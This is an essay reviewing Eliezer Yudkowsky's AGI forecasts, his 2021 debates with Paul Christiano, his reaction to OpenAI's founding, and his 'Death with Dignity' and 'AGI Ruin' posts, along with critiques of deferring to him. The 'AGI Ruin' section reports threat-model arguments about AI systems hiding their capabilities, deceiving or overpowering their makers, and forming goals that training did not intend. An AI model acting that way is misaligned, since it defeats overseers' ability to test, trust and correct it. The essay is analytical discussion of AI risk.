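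Another commenter mentioned an older bet, in which he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives. That bet is about how dangerous such an AI would be, not when it will arrive. Caplan later wrote in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that nobody else had tried to make the 2030 bet with him until Greg Colburn accepted the same terms, for $250 against $500.

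### The fire alarm

MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced Yudkowsky's longest explanation of why he wouldn't name a date, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had groups of three students fill out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups didn't react or report it. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned apathy.

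Yudkowsky thinks people in that room are mostly afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but once it rings, everyone knows that leaving is acceptable. He argued that AGI will never have such an alarm, because people will be able to dispute every sign until the end. Anyone who plans to start alignment work when AGI is clearly close will therefore start too late.

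He also argued that forecasts can't replace the alarm, since a technology can feel as remote two years before it arrives as it did fifty years before. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Outsiders are in a worse position than Wright or Fermi, because the timing depends on what the best-informed people know. And researchers who judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work is today forget how quickly their tools improve.

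At one conference, most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50 or 60%, and a paper soon afterwards reported about 70%, so the prediction still held. Yudkowsky's point was that people who spoke confidently about decades ahead had little to say about the next two years.

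He concluded that people can rarely predict timing with confidence more than a year or two ahead. He accepted that this applies equally to people who think AGI is close. He wrote that AlphaGo might have meant AGI was ten years away or less, but that neither he nor his readers knew whether it did.

One piece of his evidence is weaker than he made it look. In a 2017 survey, AI researchers who were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation gave an even chance of it happening within 121 years, while those asked about every task said 44 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that people were making up numbers. A commenter pointed out that the first group had just given dates for a series of increasingly difficult occupations, which may have led them to give a later final date. Another commenter observed that somebody rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 always expects 20 more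 rolls, even just before the last one, which shows that a forecast can reasonably stay the same until the event happens.

### Remarks from late 2021

Yudkowsky came closer to a forecast in late 2021. In LessWrong comments during his debate with Christiano, he said the final approach to AGI could begin in 2022 and be over by 2024. He called this an "antiprediction". He was expressing his ignorance by contradicting people who said it definitely couldn't start so soon. He didn't say there how likely he thought it was.

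In December 2021 Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an attack on a report by Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra had estimated how much computing power it would take to train a neural network comparable to the human brain, and when somebody could afford it. She put the chance of "transformative AI" at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky objected that the computing power needed for AGI depends on how much people know about building it, and can't be worked out from biology. He noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive as soon as computers can draw that much power.

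In the same essay he called naming particular years "cognitively harmful" and refused to translate his intuitions into probabilities, because he feared the numbers would be worse than the intuitions. He admitted that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050, and he said that Cotra's dates were too late. One LessWrong user inferred a median between about 2040 and 2045. The essay mentions 2040 only in a conditional guess, with three question marks after the year. If a method as inefficient as gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, leads to AGI, he thought it would probably do so before 2040 and before anyone found a better method.

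He had once been more willing to name years. According to the essay, at nineteen he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI to improve itself to superhuman ability.

Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's forecast was too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that a 2023 update of her model moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and that even 2043 now feels late. But it finds that the strangest and hardest parts of her method worked well, which counts against Yudkowsky's claim that the whole approach was useless.

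### Was GPT-3 a surprise?

Yudkowsky found GPT-2 shocking and thought GPT-3 added to the shock. Others in the 2021 debate thought GPT-3 fitted Christiano's view of gradual progress much better than Yudkowsky's view. Matthew Barnett supported them with a graph, included in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, of results on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text for testing language models. The graph shows perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but Barnett estimated that ordinary progress would have reached the same result in another year or two.

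Barnett first suggested that GPT-3 had impressed people because OpenAI marketed it well. He withdrew the word "marketing" after Gwern replied that OpenAI had released a paper without even tweeting it, and that many early readers found it disappointing. Gwern mainly objected that people can't tell from perplexity what a model can do. Nobody had used the graph to predict how large a model must be before it could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, and nobody could use it to predict when a model would be able to hack computers.

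Yudkowsky agreed and accused the gradualists of a "shell game". He said that after each jump in ability they pointed to a smooth line and then expected the abilities that matter to be smooth too. Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was willing to predict the money AI earned, the jobs it did or its scores on any current benchmark, and he asked Yudkowsky to propose other measures if those were wrong. Barnett added that a Google chatbot's scores for sensible and specific answers had followed perplexity closely, and that he knew of no gradualist who had said GPT-3 was impossible.

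Another commenter offered an explanation that fits both sides' views. An ability such as arithmetic may improve smoothly with model size, but companies increase the size in big steps, so a single new model can make much of the improvement at once, as GPT-3 did with arithmetic. A forecaster in 2018 could have predicted GPT-3's perplexity fairly well while having little idea what it would be able to do. That supports Yudkowsky's warning about surprises, but it's weak evidence for foom, because the jump came from people building a much larger model.

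When Christiano pressed him for examples, Yudkowsky guessed that a network of GPT-3's size could translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker if somebody found the right way to train it, but he wouldn't say when that would happen. Christiano didn't find the idea surprising, so the later success of language models at translation isn't evidence for either man's view over the other's.

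His doubts about scale were more distinctive. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he suspected that the exact GPT design, enlarged to the size Cotra had calculated for a brain, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. He guessed that it would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better", though GPT-4 didn't exist yet. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and later models have gone far beyond it.

Nobody has run the exact experiment he described. Developers have changed the design of the models as well as their size. They now also train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and give them more computing time to solve each one. Yudkowsky could fairly say that he expected new ideas to matter. But these models are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, and they have improved much more than his remark suggested they would. Many of them use "mixture of experts",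 a technique that uses only some parts of the network for each input. He had picked it as his example of a possible next step, but said that he didn't really expect it to go anywhere and wouldn't have drawn attention to it if he had.

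## How and why did his public tone darken before "AGI Ruin"?

OpenAI, the company behind GPT-3, started in December 2015 as a $1 billion research nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Its founders wanted to spread AI as broadly and evenly as they safely could. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, welcomed the launch on 11 December in MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015). He wrote that he had been talking with Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, and was excited. He was optimistic that OpenAI would produce promising alignment research as well as making AI more capable.

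In November 2021 Soares struck out the optimistic sentence and added a correction. As far as he could recall, he had felt "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" and had written only from the optimism. He had also expected OpenAI to work mainly on capabilities and hoped it would do a good amount of alignment research too, but readers could have thought he was hoping for the capabilities work as well.

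Yudkowsky's own reaction in 2015 is harder to establish. About six years later, an observer on the EA Forum recalled that the writer Gleb Tsipursky had drafted a long open letter against the launch, and that Yudkowsky had asked him not to publish it, probably in the words "Please don't." The observer could no longer find the letter, but guessed that people were trying to save the situation privately and that public hostility wouldn't help. This account fits Soares's correction, since both suggest that people at MIRI were more worried about OpenAI than they let on.

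### The 2021 thread

In 2021, during an argument about the social status of billionaires, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that the launch of OpenAI had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He claimed that it had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation" over AI, and that the net impact of the lives of the people involved was their contribution to this harm, "plus a rounding error". Readers preserved parts of what he wrote by quoting them on LessWrong and the EA Forum.

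He explained part of his reasoning that September in a chat that MIRI later published. The idea of "open AI" sounded to him like the worst possible strategy, because it also demonised anyone who tried a strategy that might work. He thought that if nobody knows how to align a powerful AI, giving the technology to everyone lets the least careful user destroy the world. He wanted a few careful groups to keep their dangerous results to themselves.

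A MIRI employee's comment, which Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed, provides some support for the claim about cooperation. According to the comment, Soares put humanity's chances in double digits for a while after a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him. He lowered his estimate when the political situation got worse, and also because he separately came to think the key people didn't understand the problem as well as he had believed.

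Many who replied to the thread doubted that OpenAI had made much difference. One LessWrong user was sceptical that AI developers would have cooperated over the previous six years without OpenAI. Another had long thought of AI as an uncontrolled race in which nobody knew all the competitors. The thread's most active defender on LessWrong said OpenAI had done harm by encouraging the belief that researchers should share everything, giving the world two leading AGI labs instead of one, and making the methods behind GPT-3 public, which drew in competitors and money. But the defender conceded that other labs would probably have appeared anyway, and that the methods would have come out eventually. If so, OpenAI brought these developments forward, which may be serious but is much less harm than Yudkowsky claimed.

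Another objection was that openness can make a race safer. If a lab knows that its rivals publish everything, it can pause to work on safety without fear of falling more than a few weeks or months behind. The defender replied that the leading labs could share results privately among themselves.

OpenAI's supporters also pointed out that it had employed leading safety researchers, including Paul Christiano. By 2021 most of them had left, several to found Anthropic, a rival company. The thread's defender added that the researchers could probably have found jobs at DeepMind instead of OpenAI.

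Another LessWrong user went further than Yudkowsky and wrote that Musk had created OpenAI before talking to anyone. Somebody pointed out that Altman had hosted a dinner in Menlo Park months before the launch to discuss starting an AI research organization. The guests included Musk, Brockman, Christiano, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, and the last three became well known for their work on AI safety. The user accepted the correction but was sad to see nobody from MIRI on the list. So the founders did consult people who worried about AI, though apparently not the most pessimistic ones.

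Some readers thought Yudkowsky shouldn't have said this on Twitter. One argued on the EA Forum that a casual remark can damage relations with OpenAI and Musk as badly as a careful critique can, while doing much less good. Others worried that Musk would become more stubborn, although he had left OpenAI's board in 2018. But an employee who had worked at OpenAI for over five years wrote that people should publicly discuss the company's effect on the risk, even though such conversations had often made the employee anxious. The employee was less hopeful about debates over what one tech executive thinks of another.

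If founding OpenAI outweighs everything else its founders did, as Yudkowsky claimed, then any part he had in inspiring it should count heavily against him too. He had done more than almost anyone to spread worry about AI risk, and an executive at Open Philanthropy had recently passed on a suggestion from the scientist Michael Nielsen that this worry helped cause the creation of both DeepMind and OpenAI.

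### The chat logs

MIRI published the September chat in November 2021. In it, Yudkowsky had answered questions from invited guests, who stayed anonymous so that they would speak candidly. More transcripts followed over the next few months. AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022) calls them the "2021 MIRI Conversations" and names Richard Ngo, Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky, Carl Shulman and Rohin Shah among the contributors.

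When one guest asked how he would redirect alignment researchers, Yudkowsky's first answer was "I don't know." He considered the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought people could only hope for a "miracle", meaning a pleasant surprise that showed he was wrong about some part of the problem, and prepare to take advantage of it. He described this as trying to die with more dignity. He also thought that almost everybody in AI safety was avoiding the hard problems. He said Christiano was one of the few people trying to have foundational ideas, but that the ideas were all wrong.

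Another guest asked whether the main difficulty was technical or social, and Yudkowsky said it was technical. He argued that even if a handful of leading projects cooperated perfectly, they wouldn't know how to align an AI powerful enough to stop the next group from building its own AGI three months to two years later.

This is hard to reconcile with the Twitter thread. If cooperation couldn't have saved anybody, then OpenAI did little harm by destroying it. Yudkowsky could answer that cooperation matters in the unlikely event of a miracle, because researchers would still need perhaps two years of quiet work to use that miracle. On that reading, OpenAI removed much of a chance that was already small, which is a more modest claim than most readers would take from the thread.

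Before the transcript came out, Yudkowsky softened it slightly by adding a preface saying that at least some of the top people at DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to him the sort who would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He added it because Andrew Critch, another researcher, had reminded him that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling, since people who think it impossible won't try.

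### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* on LessWrong. A reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, reduces the post to three claims: humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plausible plan; the right aim is to maximise the log odds of survival; and the way to do that is to think in terms of dying with dignity.

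If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. Going from a 1% chance to a 2% chance roughly doubles the odds, and so does going from 50% to 67%. Someone who counts log odds gives the two improvements about the same credit, though one adds a single percentage point and the other adds seventeen. Log odds and probability rise together, so someone choosing between two certain improvements would make the same choice with either measure. Counting log odds mainly affects morale, because it lets people who expect to lose still see their work as progress.

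The reply accepted the first two claims for the sake of argument and rejected the third. Its author found the phrase demotivating and depressing, and preferred "outs", a card-game term for the cards that could still let a losing player win.

The date made people wonder how much of this Yudkowsky meant. The post ended with a question about whether it was an April Fools' joke, and his answer didn't settle it. According to the MIRI employee's endorsed comment, only that answer and the title were jokes. The rest honestly stated his views, though he didn't mean a survival chance of "0%" literally. MIRI hadn't given up, and it didn't require its staff to think in these terms. They didn't all share his pessimism, either. In a survey a year earlier, five people who said they worked at MIRI put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

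TIME (2023) later reported that Yudkowsky had "admitted defeat", that MIRI was changing its mission, and that this was "no April Fools' joke". As evidence, the magazine mentioned that MIRI doesn't match its employees' retirement savings. But a spokesperson explained that AI would disrupt the future "for worse or for better", which isn't the same as expecting everyone to die. TIME was right that the pessimism was sincere, but MIRI wasn't changing its mission.

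The post caused far more alarm than the transcript had in November, although the transcript contained the same message and even the word "dignity". Some readers complained that Yudkowsky had announced near-certain doom without explaining what had changed his mind, and that he had dismissed other people's research without telling them what to do instead. Because of the post, at least one other reader stopped believing that MIRI had a plan for solving the problem and decided to take personal responsibility for it.

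### "AGI Ruin"

Two months later, on 5 June, Yudkowsky (2022) gave his reasons in *AGI Ruin*, whose 43 numbered points he called "a poorly organized list of individual rants". He would accept a powerful AGI that did something useful on a huge scale and had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought alignment was possible, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

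His central argument is that people must succeed on the "first critical try". Engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would survive a failure here. Tests on weaker systems help less than they seem to, because some problems appear only once an AI is capable enough to deceive or overpower its makers. Waiting doesn't solve the problem either, because computer chips are everywhere and knowledge of the methods keeps spreading. So he thinks the first group to build AGI must use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everybody else from building a dangerous one. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he says he doesn't advocate this.

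The longest part is about training. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people invented contraception. Yudkowsky infers that training an AI to score well on some measure won't reliably make that measure its goal, especially in situations unlike its training. He then argues that researchers can't check an AI's goals by looking inside it, and that the AI safety field isn't making real progress.

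Several of these arguments had already appeared in his short posts:

| Argument in "AGI Ruin" | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| An AI can pass human ability quickly, without learning from people | His 2017 essay on AlphaGo Zero |
| People may not understand why a superhuman plan works, even after seeing it | The air conditioner in his March 2016 Facebook post (he moved the baffled inventor from the 11th century to the 13th) |
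| An AI can hide how capable it is | The March 2016 post and the 2020 GPT-3 thread |
| Nobody can tell what a large neural network is thinking | The GPT-3 thread |
| A civilization likely to survive would have started earlier and would have a plan | His 2014 Tumblr story about dath ilan |

Much of his case depends on arguments about training that are mostly missing from those posts. Someone who followed him only on Facebook and Twitter would have known that he was worried, but could hardly have worked out why he was close to certain.

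The most common disagreement was about the pivotal act. One commenter explained that many alignment researchers expect AI to improve gradually, with no project far ahead and with smaller disasters as warnings. On that view, no single group has to save the world in one move, but careful developers need to stay ahead of careless ones and catch failures early. Yudkowsky expects faster progress and a harder problem, so he thinks this won't be enough.

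### Why did the tone change?

His estimates did get worse. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) notes that Yudkowsky remembers putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. By 2022 he was treating it as almost certain, and TIME gave his figure as 99% the following year. One reason was MIRI's own research. In December 2020, Soares announced that the programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had also shocked Yudkowsky. The MIRI employee described a slow change from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier".

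A slow change in his estimates doesn't explain such a large change in what he said in public, so he probably also became more willing to speak. The same employee said a likely reason for "Death with Dignity" was that Yudkowsky and Soares had come to think humanity's chances would improve if people talked more candidly. Soares's correction shows that MIRI's public statements in 2015 left out some of the pessimism. It describes only Soares's feelings, but Yudkowsky's request to Tsipursky supports the same conclusion. A LessWrong user who compared MIRI before and after 2022 thought the main difference was that it had stopped playing along with AI companies and become openly critical.

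Twitter explains less of the change, since it may have made Yudkowsky ruder but doesn't seem to have made him more pessimistic. It probably affected the wording of the OpenAI thread, which was an aside in an argument about something else but set off discussions on two other sites. One of LessWrong's administrators observed that almost everybody who posts a lot online ends up snapping at people, and that Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Soares contains no such snapping. But he was just as pessimistic in that book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as well as in the long chat transcripts and "AGI Ruin".

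### Should people defer to him?

"Death with Dignity" frightened many people even though it offered hardly any new arguments. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, took this as a sign that they were relying on Yudkowsky's judgment. On 19 June 2022, two weeks after "AGI Ruin", Garfinkel argued that they shouldn't trust Yudkowsky's risk estimates more than those of other smart people who had thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel put the risk this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he still considered extremely high.

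He gave six examples, and admitted that he had picked them because they were bad:

- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would wipe out humanity by default.
- In 2001 he thought his small team would build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson he imagined a few programmers making a sudden breakthrough with little computing power, whereas progress since then has needed huge amounts of it.
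- He treated his early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they had large gaps.
- He relied on "coherence arguments", which try to derive how advanced AI will behave from the mathematics of rational choice, and which other researchers have since criticised.
- He hadn't publicly acknowledged this record.

Only the nanotechnology and 2001 forecasts had clearly failed by then. The coherence example is the weakest. Defenders thought the critics had misunderstood the argument, and Garfinkel later said he might remove the example.

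Richard Ngo, one of the researchers in the 2021 conversations, agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident but rejected the conclusion. He thought that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that more cautious people look better mainly because they have made no big claims. He added that the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can, had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's position over the previous decade. Garfinkel replied that having important ideas first doesn't make someone good at judging how likely those ideas are to be true. Most people in the discussion already took AI risk seriously, he said, so they needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

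Ngo doubted that the exact number mattered much. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind some project, and everyone else gives them a 10% chance of being true. A funder who halves Yudkowsky's confidence to 45% and gives his view 30% of the weight arrives at 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or 20.5%. That only roughly doubles the project's apparent value, and a factor of two rarely decides a grant in such an uncertain field.

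Rohin Shah answered that the differences could be far larger. If AI will destroy the world in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, then work to prevent extinction from engineered diseases matters only in the one remaining case. For somebody who puts the danger from AI below 50%, the same work keeps more than half its value. Ngo responded that people should let each worldview control a share of their resources instead of averaging its numbers into every decision. Shah pointed out that they would still have to choose the size of Yudkowsky's share, and that cutting it from 50% to 30% would move a fifth of their resources.

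Shah seems right that the numbers matter to funders, and Ngo seems right that they matter less to a researcher looking for ideas. Garfinkel's examples are a good reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence, but we can't tell from a list of his mistakes how he compares with other experts unless somebody examines their records too. Garfinkel more or less accepted this afterwards, writing that he should have either defended his overall claim about deference properly or dropped it. He still thought Yudkowsky's record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.
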